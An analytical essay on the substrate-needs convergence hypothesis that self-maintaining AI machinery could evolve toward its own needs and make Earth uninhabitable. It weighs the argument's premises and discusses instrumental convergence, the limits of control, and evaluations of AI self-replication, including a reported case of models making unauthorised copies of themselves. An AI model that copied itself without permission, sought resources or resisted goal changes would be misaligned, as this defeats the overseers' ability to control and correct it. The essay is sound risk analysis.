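# Evolutionary selection on self-maintaining AI hardware and code, and the substrate-needs convergence argument

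## The hypothesis and how it differs from instrumental convergence

Substrate-needs convergence is a hypothesis about machinery that can keep itself running without human labour. According to the hypothesis, evolutionary selection would push such machinery toward producing whatever conditions its own parts need, even if no system in it had that aim. "Substrate" here means the physical material and structure that make up a system, such as silicon hardware or living cells. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises research programmes in AI safety, developed the idea. They conclude that the machinery would in time make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

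In a hypothetical data centre, robots maintain 1,000 machines. Ten run a new version of the cooling-control module, and the other 990 run the old one. Each month, 10 percent of the machines with the old module break down, compared with 5 percent of those with the new one. The robots replace each broken machine and copy onto the replacement the software of a randomly chosen working neighbour. Because fewer machines with the new module break down, that neighbour is slightly more likely to run it than it would have been a month earlier. The ratio of new to old therefore grows every month by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Bad luck could eliminate the new module while only ten machines run it. Leaving luck aside, it reaches half the machines after 85 months, about seven years, and 99 percent of them after fourteen years.

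The module spread because the machines running it were still there when the robots made copies. Nothing in the data centre was pursuing this outcome. The robots have no goal related to cooling, nobody has compared the two versions, and the module is only code that runs a fan.

### Where the hypothesis came from

Landry developed the argument in a set of essays, including a dialogue called *No People as Pets*. Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* summarizes the dialogue in plain language. According to the summary, Landry concludes that no outside method can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any task a person can, in line with human interests in the long term. He also concludes that any attempt to use AGI eventually ends all carbon-based life.

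In a March 2023 podcast conversation, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry calls this process substrate needs convergence. He starts from the fact that parts corrode, so anything physical needs maintenance and replacements to continue existing. Engineers who are tired of doing maintenance will build a part that corrodes less, or one that does more. Over many rounds of this, the designs approach two states, continuing to exist and increasing the capacity to do so. He calls these fixed points, a mathematical term for states that a process stays in once it reaches them.

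Jim Rutt, the host and a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, objected that many of the first living cells must have been unable to reproduce. Landry replied that those cells are no longer here. Rutt then said that if there were 10,000 early AGIs in 2050 and only a few tended to grow and modify themselves, those few would dominate by 2100. Landry accepted this version of his argument and added that the process would still run if the machines were only a tenth as smart as people.

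The corrosion example is weaker than it looks, because the engineers in it want parts that last. Landry thinks this makes no difference, since the fixed points are the same whether the pressure comes from inside the machinery or from the people around it. That seems right for corrosion, where the engineers want the same trait that helps a part last longer. It would not be right for a trait that made a part last longer but do its job worse.

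Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, acknowledges Landry as his mentor and states the argument more explicitly. He first redefines general AI as AI that can operate and maintain its own components in the physical world as well as optimise inside its own simulations. By this definition, a corporation that had automated its whole chain of production and no longer needed people would be a general AI, and so would an entire economy. He prefers the word "machinery" to "machine" because he doubts that the boundary between one agent and many would hold for systems that swap parts and copy code over long distances. His argument therefore focuses on components, which are anything the machinery can replace or copy, from a code module to a chip or a production line.

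Ellen then reasons as follows. Components wear out, so the machinery has to make replacements, which requires maintaining the right conditions at mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants. The population of components also keeps changing as the machinery learns new code and builds new hardware. Every component affects its surroundings, mostly in ways nobody planned. Some of these effects happen to help keep that kind of component in repair or in production, and components with such effects become more common. The population therefore drifts toward creating the conditions it needs. Those conditions suit chips and factories, which have little in common with human bodies, so Ellen concludes that people die. He thinks the relevant period is decades to centuries and cites Landry's estimate of under 500 years.

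Most newcomers meet the argument through Will Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which condenses it into nine steps. Ellen checked the draft for accuracy. Petillo does not say whether he believes the argument, but he reports that he became less sceptical as he came to understand it. He claims only to show that it is plausible. Other statements of the argument are much stronger. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts that starts with Petillo's summary, says the theory claims that no one can build a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, even in principle. On that view, the only safe course is never to build AGI.

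### Instrumental convergence

The better-known convergence argument is about AI systems that plan. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named this idea instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a system built to prove theorems and a system built to make paperclips will each get more done if it stays switched on, has more computing power and keeps its present goal. Each therefore has a reason to seek those things, provided that it can predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

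Ellen describes substrate-needs convergence as the "hidden complement" of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence comes from internal optimisation, in which a system shapes its code to serve explicit goals, while substrate-needs convergence comes from external selection, with "all components being selected for (an expanding set of) implicit needs". A need is implicit when a component depends on something that nothing in the system represents. For example, a chip fails without clean power and dry air, even if nothing in the code represents either. Selection could act on any component, including a chip, a pipe or a layout of factory machines, whereas planning acts directly only on the code that does the planning.

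Instrumental convergence and selection can both lead to more computing hardware, so counting chips would not show which process was responsible. Ellen's example of instrumental convergence is a system that plans to produce more hardware because more hardware lets it simulate the future more accurately. Selection could also increase the amount of hardware, if the production lines that happened to make the chips they ran on were the ones that stayed in operation.

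The difference shows up when something helps a machine last longer but doesn't serve the goal. Suppose machines with the new cooling module break down less because the module makes them turn away heavy jobs. A planner whose goal is to get the jobs done has good reason to delete it. If no one checks, the module still spreads by a factor of 1.056 a month, and the data centre does less and less work. Removing the planner would end instrumental convergence but not substrate-needs convergence, which would stop if the robots no longer copied from whatever was still running.

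This is why Landry and Ellen think that good goals are not enough. If instrumental convergence were the only danger, a system whose goals matched those of its makers would seek power and resources on their behalf, and the task would be to get the goals right. Petillo lists four requirements of the usual approach to alignment: developers must be able to instil goals reliably, the goals must be acceptable to the developers, they must also be acceptable to humanity as a whole, and people must use the safe systems instead of unsafe ones. Substrate-needs convergence adds the requirement that safe systems stay safe at large scale and over long periods, which its proponents say nothing could meet. On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry described the two convergences as reinforcing each other. Selection would create and maintain the conditions in which power-seeking planners could appear, and such planners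 would speed up the rest of the process.

### Lewontin's conditions

*The Units of Selection* (1970), by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, gives the standard short account of what natural selection requires. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation). The differences must affect how well they survive or reproduce (differential fitness). Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the population at large, so that an advantage carries over to the next generation (heredity). The data centre meets all three conditions, and removing any one of them stops the spread of the new module. If every machine ran the same module, selection would have no differences to act on. If both modules failed equally often, their shares would change only by chance. Without heredity, for example if the robots loaded every replacement machine from a master copy of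 the old module instead of copying a neighbour, the new module would still make machines more durable, but no replacement would carry it. The ten machines that run it would dwindle to fewer than one, on average, within four years.

Lewontin pointed out that his conditions for evolution apply to anything with variation, reproduction and heredity, whether or not it has genes or cells or is even alive. Landry relies on the same generality when he describes evolution as a mathematical process that need not involve biology. But the conditions are stated in terms of parents and offspring, so extending them from organisms to factories requires a separate argument. A copied piece of software has something like a parent, while a chip factory whose machines have all been replaced over thirty years does not, at least in the ordinary sense.

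### Six premises

Petillo starts his nine steps with the limits of what any system can predict and control, and introduces evolution later. The six premises below reconstruct the argument starting from evolution, and separate claims that evidence could settle from claims that rest on definitions or proofs.

1. *The machinery maintains and rebuilds itself without human labour.* Ellen makes this part of the definition of general AI, so as a statement about general AI it cannot be false. Whether any such machinery will ever exist is an empirical question about mines, factories and robots. If it never does, people keep the power to withhold parts, electricity and repairs, and the conclusion that they could not stop the process fails. Landry would still hold on to something, because he thinks the same pressures already act through companies and their engineers.

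2. *Its components vary and pass on their differences.* This is empirical. Petillo points out that variation in machinery goes well beyond random errors such as a flipped bit, and includes newly learned code, changes in assembled hardware and new connections between old parts. All of that bears on how much components differ. It leaves open how faithfully replacements preserve the differences. If they do not preserve them, the machinery may still lose its flimsier parts, but improvements in lasting cannot build on one another, and the conclusion that it moves steadily in one direction fails.

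3. *Some variants persist, or have more successors, because of their effects.* Part of this is close to a truism, since whatever exists today is whatever has lasted until today. Landry's answer about the early cells draws on that part. It is too weak to support much, because a pebble that happened to lie out of the rain has also lasted. The substantial claim is causal and empirical: components differ in what they do to their surroundings, and those effects in turn change how long that kind of component stays around. If that is false, the mix of components changes only by luck, and there is no convergence on anything.

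4. *No person or planner decides which variants those are.* This is partly conceptual, because it depends on what counts as deciding. Somebody wrote the rule that the robots copy a working neighbour, though nobody chose the cooling module. It is also partly empirical. If people do hold the choice, the process is closer to the breeding of farm animals, and the traits that spread are the ones the breeder wants. Components would go on changing, but the conclusion that they change toward their own needs whatever anyone intends would fail.

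5. *Monitoring and correction cannot cancel the result.* Landry and Ellen argue for this on principle. Landry appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Ellen argues that the control needed exceeds the control possible. To a critic it can look more like an empirical matter of rates: how fast do harmful variants arise, and how fast can something find and remove them? If the premise is false, selection of this sort is a real but manageable nuisance, and the claim that disaster is inevitable fails.

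6. *The favoured conditions are ones that people cannot survive.* This is an empirical claim about chemistry, physics and geography. Ellen notes that human bodies need something near room temperature throughout life, whereas hardware can stand a far wider range. He writes that hardware also needs the wider range, but tolerating extremes is a different thing from needing them, and most chips work perfectly well in a room where people are comfortable. Manufacturing gives him a better case, since chip production involves temperatures and chemicals that kill people. If the premise is false, the machinery may well converge on its own needs while people go on living beside it.

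The first four premises are enough for the claim that self-sufficient machinery would drift toward serving its own components. The claim that humans would go extinct also requires the last two. Much of the writing on the subject uses one name for both claims, and *Substrate Needs Convergence* includes an uninhabitable Earth in its opening description of the theory. But one can consistently think the drift is likely and extinction is unlikely.

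Some of Petillo's steps have no exact counterpart here. His eighth, that artificial self-sustaining systems would have a competitive advantage over biological life, falls under the sixth premise, because deadly conditions inside a chip factory would harm people outside only if the machinery could impose those conditions where people live. Conversely, his version has no separate step for heredity. He calls it uncontroversial that selection favours growth once there is unpredictable variation, and he asks anyone who disagrees to consider whether they are really objecting to another step, such as the one about control.

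In the discussion below Petillo's summary, several readers agreed that the main crux is his fifth step, about control, which corresponds to the fifth premise above. A year earlier, a commenter on Ellen's post had attacked the same point, arguing that an aligned AI with no rivals would notice the danger and deliberately decide the state of the world instead of leaving it to selection. Someone who already grants the evolutionary steps would naturally object here, but it is less obvious that one should grant them. Commenters discussed whether hardware has anything like heredity far less than whether a superintelligence could fix its own mistakes.

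Landry's confidence is also hard to reconcile with an argument that has six premises. He suggested on The Jim Rutt Show that the risk from both convergences together, over the coming millennia, could not be below 99.99 percent. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would get a 26 percent chance of reaching the conclusion through this argument. Getting to 99.99 percent would require an average of about 99.998 percent per premise. Confidence that high normally comes from a proof, but Ellen left formal reasoning out of his post to keep it short. When a reader of Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, the reply was a request for patience, on the grounds that people had to understand the overall argument before it was worth discussing how to formalise it.

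## What it takes for machinery to maintain and rebuild itself

In the hypothetical data centre, the spread of the new cooling module depends on a steady supply of new hardware from outside. The robots replace about 100 machines in the first month, and they have installed about 7,900 replacements by the time half the machines have the module. If deliveries stopped on the first day, the module's share would still rise, but by the time it reached half, the expected number of working machines would be about 0.25.

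Premise 1 requires machinery that needs no such supply. Software can copy itself onto existing machines with little more than a network connection and free storage. Robots can repair machines if someone delivers the parts. Making the parts is harder, since it takes refined materials and specialised tools, and building the mines, factories and power stations needed to produce them is hardest. "Self-replication" is a common name for all of this, from a program copying itself to another server to a factory building a second factory. The robots in the data centre only copy software and do repairs, whereas Ellen's definition of general AI also requires making the parts and building the infrastructure behind them.

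### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Living things have become more complicated over generations, but there seemed to be good reason to expect machines to become simpler. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another has to contain a full description of it as well as rules for assembling it. Von Neumann gave his answer in lectures in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

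He imagined a machine floating in a container with a practically unlimited supply of parts. The parts come in a dozen or so simple kinds, such as girders, switches, muscle-like pieces that contract, and tools that weld or cut. The machine carries a description in the form of a chain of girders. A side piece on a link stands for a one and a bare link stands for a zero, so the chain works like a punched tape. Write φ(X) for the chain that describes how to build some machine X. The rest of the machine has three units:

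- The constructor, A, follows any chain φ(X) and builds X out of the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns any chain into two identical chains. It does not follow the instructions in them.
- The controller, C, switches the other two units on and off.

The controller, given φ(X), starts the copier, which leaves two chains. It then starts the constructor, which builds X and destroys one of the chains. Finally, the controller ties the remaining chain to X and separates the pair from the machine. This is ordinary manufacturing unless X is A + B + C, the machine itself. In that case, the machine starts with φ(A + B + C) and produces another A + B + C with its own copy of φ(A + B + C), which can do the same again. The parent no longer has a description, but Burks points out that it would keep one if the copier left three chains instead of two.

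People had objected that no such machine could exist. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's design avoids this because the chain describes only the three units. The copier then makes a chain for the offspring by duplicating the parent's link by link, without interpreting it.

In this design, offspring inherit changes to the chain but not changes to the parent's body. A fourth unit, D, can do some other job, such as drilling, if the chain is extended to describe it. If an accident bends the parent's drill, the offspring still gets a straight one, because the constructor follows the chain rather than copying the parent's body. If an accident alters the chain's description of the drill, the parent's own drill stays the same, but the offspring gets a different drill and a copy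 of the altered chain, so its own offspring get the different drill too. Von Neumann compared this to an inheritable mutation. Most random changes have worse effects. Damage to A, B or C usually stops the parent from reproducing, and a change to the chain's description of those units leaves the offspring sterile. In a real factory, design files and control code would serve the same purpose as the chain.

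Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine that rebuilds itself and passes on changes is logically possible. It shows much less about factories, because it assumes that the parts are already available, and his first design left out energy. He admitted that by taking the parts as given he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also thought that machines below some minimum size could only build machines simpler than themselves. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but had no good estimate.

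### Closure

How hard it is for a machine to reproduce depends on what its surroundings already supply. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot to duplicate itself. The study team wanted something far more demanding, a factory on the Moon that would start from a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from lunar soil. Much of their work concerned closure, the share of its own parts, materials and operations that a production system supplies for itself. To replicate fully, the factory must be able to make every one of its parts, down to the last screw. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that it must also make every tool used to make those parts.

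The NASA team distinguished closure in matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can do all the mining, refining, shaping and assembly needed to build itself. It has energy closure if it generates enough power, in the right form, to do this work. It has information closure if it can direct the whole process without outside supervision. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make it quickly enough. If it makes bearings more slowly than they wear out, it will deteriorate even if it can make every part.

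A plant with high closure can still fail for lack of one part. Suppose a plant has 500 machine tools built from 1,000 types of part. It makes 990 of the types and buys the other ten, including a controller chip that every tool needs. Each month 4 percent of the chips fail, so the plant uses 20 a month, and it has 240 in store when the supplier closes down. The plant runs normally for a year, until the store is empty. Tools then stop as their chips fail, and about 17 months later half of them are idle. The real decline would be faster, because some of the idle tools were making the other 990 types.

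A plant that made only 500 of its 1,000 types, with a year's stock of the other 500, would have begun to fail at the same time. A plant can last alone only until its first essential part runs out, so the percentage of closure is a poor guide to how long it will last. The NASA team's "Tukey ratio" has a similar weakness. It divides the mass of outside supplies by the mass of everything the system needs, and chips weigh so little that they barely affect it.

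Suppose the plant's robots respond by building a chip factory that contains 5,000 further types of part, 4,000 of which the plant can already make. The plant now makes the ten types it used to buy, but the enlarged system contains 6,000 types and cannot make 1,000 of them, so closure has fallen from 99 percent to 83 percent. NASA's team described the general problem that filling each gap requires new machines, and building those machines may open new gaps.

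They also said that the process ends only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part that is not already on the list. If that average is *m*, a system that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with 1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 1,000/(1 − *m*) parts, which is 2,000 when *m* is a half and 10,000 when *m* is nine-tenths.

In practice the list must end somewhere, because the world economy already has closure, meaning that people and machines together make every machine. NASA's team described an industrial nation as a growing, self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines, but did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

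Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put the achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. Engineers sometimes called the remainder "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make. The NASA team's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The last few percent of closure also require processing the most soil. The team calculated that a lunar factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of useful output to reach 90 percent closure in materials. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a factory that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry in the 1970s. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and ship the rest from Earth.

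Those numbers are for lunar soil, and industry on Earth has concentrated ores. The comparison between the two designs still seems useful. Machinery that needs few materials and simple parts would be much easier to close than the machinery people use now. It is less clear that such machinery could run itself, because information closure requires computers, and powerful computers consist largely of the parts that NASA's team expected to import.

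Partial closure could also be a temporary stage. In *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2017) propose sending the Moon equipment that cannot fully replicate. People on Earth would operate it remotely at first, and it would gradually make more of its own parts until it needed no deliveries or operators. Using a model they describe as simple, they estimate that this would take as little as 12 tonnes of cargo and about 20 years. Nobody has tried the scheme.

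### Chips, data centres and robots today

In NASA's lunar scenario, microelectronics were a small extra that a rocket could bring, but AI depends mainly on them. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. ASML gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, two German firms with specialised suppliers of their own. ASML's engineers also service the machines in customers' factories. Machinery that made such chips for itself would have to replace all these firms and their suppliers, down to the tools that polish the mirrors and the people who know how to adjust them.

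Some of these plants are already highly automated. In a modern chip factory, overhead carriers move wafers between tools, and people mostly look after the tools. When a drive or circuit board fails in a large data centre, software can shift the work to other machines within seconds, but a technician usually replaces the part. Robot manufacture comes closest to machines building their own kind. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years run lines on which robots assemble robots with nobody present for long stretches. People still design, install and repair these lines, which depend on deliveries of bearings, gears and chips.

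So premise 1 is not true of any machinery that exists today, and whether it will become true is harder to judge. In 1980, NASA's team thought it highly unlikely that people would disappear from industry on Earth in the near term. The team thought full automation of replication would almost certainly become possible in the long term, but left open whether it would be economical. Since then, AI has contributed most to information closure. The team imagined a lunar factory controlled by human-supervised computers on Earth, and much of that planning and control now looks like work that software could do. Comparable progress is hard to find in making a factory's materials and parts without relying on the rest of the economy.

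### Copying software

Recent tests of self-replication in AI cover only the easiest part of the list, copying software onto machines that people have built and keep running. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. Models did best on simplified versions of the early stages and struggled with the later ones. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

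A model with a 60 percent success rate on separate tasks may rarely complete the whole sequence. If replication took ten independent steps and the model had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all ten about 0.6 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model can often try again, so the true figure could be much higher. AISI claims only that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, while a model that can do all of them might still fail to put them together.

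Later assessments disagree about how much progress has been made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that losing control of an AI system would require it to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and that current systems cannot do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously, and another 2025 study, by Black and colleagues, as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither study showed a model that kept replicating without human help when it faced realistic obstacles.

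*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), written by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, takes a more alarming view. It states that current systems have already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-replication, because the paper's evidence includes the study by Pan and colleagues, which, according to the October review, did not demonstrate the full loop from end to end. The paper also cites a 2026 preprint, not included in the review's comparison, in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves.

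Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news article on the December report, quotes AISI as saying there is "not yet evidence" that models try to replicate spontaneously. But AISI's scores are for models from summer 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so the claim that software cannot copy itself in the wild is a weak basis for an argument about 2027.

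Even complete success at self-copying would leave the case for premise 1 roughly unchanged. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that copying a file takes an operating system, which is not in the file. Like NASA's robot with the fuse, a model that had copied itself to a thousand servers would have supplied a small piece of something otherwise complete. People would still supply the buildings, electricity and replacement drives, and the copies would disappear as the servers wore out or their owners wiped them.

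Evolution does not require closure, however. Viruses evolve very quickly, even though the cells they infect supply almost all of the machinery that copies them. Code that spread across other people's computers could likewise undergo selection long before any factory could rebuild itself. Müller and colleagues worry about something close to this. It differs from the danger Landry and Ellen describe because such code would still depend on working data centres and the technicians who maintain them.

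### What follows if closure stays partial

As long as people make some of the essential parts, they can withhold them. They also decide which designs stay in production, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. A chip that lasts unusually long but computes badly will have no successors if its manufacturer stops making it. This casts doubt on premise 4 as well as premise 1.

Partial closure also changes what the machinery needs. Suppose its components come from a factory whose staff need food, clean air and moderate temperatures. Components whose side effects poisoned the staff would cut off their own supply, while those whose side effects helped keep the factory open would become more common. As long as this dependence lasted, the selection that the substrate-needs convergence argument expects to make the Earth uninhabitable would tend to keep at least some people alive. It would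 not protect people whose work the machinery did not need, and it would not guarantee the others a good life.

The power to withhold parts is also weaker than it sounds. If one of fifty suppliers refuses an order, the other forty-nine can fill it. Refusal works much better when a part has a single source, as with ASML's lithography machines. But people might rely on the same machinery for their food and electricity, and then a boycott would hurt them first. Small parts are also easy to store. The plant with 500 machine tools could run for a century on 24,000 chips, if chips lasted that long in storage, and a century is well within the decades to centuries that Ellen has in mind.

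Landry and Ellen could reply that the dependence will not last, because full closure can come about without anyone aiming at it. Each firm automates its own step when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, and the last human job in the chain could go the same way as the others. Ellen's example of a corporation that has automated its whole chain of production would be the end of that process. NASA's finding that the last few percent cost the most is a weak objection to this. In NASA's calculation the expensive remainder was scarce chemical elements, but here it is labour, and a firm that gets rid of labour often saves money.

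A better answer is that people can anticipate this. A government that wanted to remain able to shut the machinery down could require human labour at a few steps in making parts that are hard to produce and do not store well. This would be far less work than supervising every component. But the requirement would add to production costs every year, and firms in countries without it would have lower costs.

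## Variation and heredity in code and hardware

The cooling module spread through the hypothetical data centre because the robots copied each replacement's software from a working neighbour. That rule guarantees heredity, but real components may have none. When a technician replaces a worn fan with another from the same box, the new fan inherits nothing from the old one. But a programmer who starts a project by copying an old one passes on almost everything, including unnoticed faults. Premise 2, that components vary and pass on their differences, could therefore be true of some kinds of component but not others.

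The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), distinguishes three kinds of reproducer:

- A simple reproducer makes more of its kind with its own machinery, and none of its parts can do the same. A bacterium is the usual example.
- A collective reproducer has parts that can reproduce by themselves. An oak is one, because its cells divide.
- A scaffolded reproducer depends on something else to copy it. Viruses and genes are examples, since cells do the copying.

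Software, like a virus, can undergo selection although something else does the copying. Things that nothing copies at all are a harder case.

### Source code and system prompts

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into instructions. It is a scaffolded reproducer, because it relies on an external computer, operating system and electricity supply to be copied. Copies are normally exact, so nearly all the variation comes from people and AI systems editing the code to fix a fault, add a feature or adapt it to new hardware. These edits may have unintended effects. For example, a change that makes a program record its activity more thoroughly might also make it slower to respond to a shutdown command.

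If a programmer copies a whole project and develops the copy separately, the original is clearly its parent. More often, a programmer combines modules from several projects and borrows ideas from others without copying them. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements this freely, because lines of descent become tangled. Nettle's *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) cites a similar point from Godfrey-Smith, that a thing with too many parents has no parents at all.

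This objection is stronger against whole programs than against their pieces. Bacteria often pick up genes from other species, and selection still acts on the genes. Similarly, a file-compression module used in ten thousand programs can have a clear line of versions, each made from the one before, even if none of those programs has a clear parent. Ellen's definition of a component includes code modules, so his argument doesn't require whole programs to have lineages.

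A system prompt is text that an operator puts before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave. It is a scaffolded reproducer, and its parent is usually the previous version. People edit prompts, and an AI agent may write instructions for the agent that takes over its work. An exact copy of a prompt may not preserve its effect. Suppose the instruction "answer briefly" makes one model write 80 words and another 200. If the operator keeps the prompt but switches from the first model to the second, the new system inherits the instruction but loses much of the brevity. The brevity depended on both the prompt and the model, so it is inherited reliably only when both are passed on.

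### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. Copying the weights produces an identical model. Most new variation comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer further trains an existing model, the parent, on new data. Developers also merge the weights of two or more models, which gives the new model several parents.

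Fine-tuning could in principle erase the traits a model inherits from its pretrained parent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model separately on each set, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Models with the same pretrained parent had more similar biases than models that shared only the fine-tuning data, and the random seed made a small difference.

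The experiment shows that a parent model's behaviour can survive further training on someone else's data. It does not show whether the architecture or the original training data was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. It also measured biases, which may be unrelated to how long people keep using a model.

A model can also inherit traits from another by training on its outputs instead of starting from its weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up the teacher's trait or a related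 one, so the copy can be inexact. It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, this kind of inheritance may be easy to avoid.

### Chips and production lines

No two chips are identical, even if they come from the same silicon wafer. Slight differences in the width of a wire or the concentration of an impurity make some chips faster and others leakier, and manufacturers test them and charge more for the fast ones. Heat and current then wear chips out at different rates. Later chips don't inherit any of these differences, just as the offspring of von Neumann's machine don't inherit its bent drill, because the factory makes each chip from a design file and not by copying another chip.

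Design files have parents, since engineers usually start from the previous year's design. The file is therefore the scaffolded reproducer, and the chip is more like its body. The rest of the inheritance is in the production line, in the temperatures, timings and gas mixtures used to make chips from the file. Two factories given the same file will therefore make chips that differ in consistent ways.

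Chip production lines vary because tools wear, replacement machines differ slightly from the old ones, and technicians keep adjusting the settings. If the owner writes an adjustment into the official recipe, the next line built from that recipe inherits it. Intel has gone further than most companies in copying whole factories. Under its Copy Exactly policy, a new chip factory duplicates the equipment, settings and procedures of the factory where engineers developed the process. This best-known example shows that heredity between production lines can be strong, but Intel uses the policy to prevent variation, because a small unexplained difference can ruin a large share of the chips.

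Today's production lines are scaffolded reproducers at most, since people and outside suppliers build them. If a line's robots built more robots, and those built a second line, it would be a collective reproducer. Godfrey-Smith thinks collectives are most like organisms when each new one grows from a small beginning, such as a fertilised egg, because a change at that stage affects the whole body. NASA's 100-ton lunar seed would have been such a beginning. Most factories never produce another factory, and whether selection can act on them without parents and offspring is a separate question.

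### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple equation for how much of a selected advantage reaches the next generation:

R = h²S

S is the selected parents' average minus the whole population's average. R is their offspring's average minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that the offspring keep.

Suppose a company runs many versions of a coding agent, which use an average of 1,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task. The company selects and copies versions that average 60 fewer tokens, and the copies average 30 fewer than the original 1,000. The selection differential S is −60 and the response R is −30, so the heritability h², which is R/S, is 0.5.

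Half the advantage disappeared, but the software may still have copied perfectly. Some of the selected agents used few tokens because they had easy tasks that week, and their copies did not inherit those tasks. Another round with the same S and h² would save another 30 tokens, but only if new versions of the software kept appearing. Once every agent runs the same software, the remaining differences are due to luck and h² is zero.

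The equation also shows that chips of a single design lack heritable variation. Suppose such chips last eight years on average, and a data centre picks out those that lasted ten. It orders replacements from the same design file, which also last eight years on average, so S is 2, R is 0, and h² is 0.

Suppose the data centre started with equal numbers of two designs, one lasting seven years on average and the other nine. Again, the chips it picks out lasted ten years on average, and three-quarters of them have the better design. If it orders replacements in the same proportions, they will last 8.5 years on average, so R is 0.5 and h² is 0.25. A chip's long life is weak evidence of a good design, so the data centre has ordered more of the better design even though no chip has copied itself. If someone ordered replacements without regard to which chips had lasted, there would be no connection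 between the lifespans of the selected chips and those of the replacements.

### Redesign and the Price equation

The breeder's equation works when offspring differ from their parents only in ways that average out. Engineers who improve a component as they copy it violate that assumption. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers both cases:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

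Here z is the value of some trait in a component, such as the number of tokens an agent uses, and w is the number of successors it has. Bars mark averages over the population. Δz is the difference in z between a component and its successors, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z.

The first term on the right is the selection term. It is negative if components that use fewer tokens have more successors, and zero if the number of successors is unrelated to token use. The second term, the transmission term, is the average change in token use between a component and its successors, where a component with three successors counts three times.

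Suppose there are two agents. One uses 900 tokens per task and has three successors, while the other uses 1,100 and has one. The average starts at 1,000. If all four successors are exact copies, the new average is 950, and the whole change of −50 comes from selection. Deliberate redesign enters through the second term:

| Change made to every successor | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
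| None | −50 | 0 | 950 |
| Engineers cut 80 tokens | −50 | −80 | 870 |
| Engineers add a check costing 50 tokens | −50 | +50 | 1,000 |
| Engineers add a check costing 80 tokens | −50 | +80 | 1,030 |

In the last row, the agents use more tokens than before, although selection favoured the ones that used fewer.

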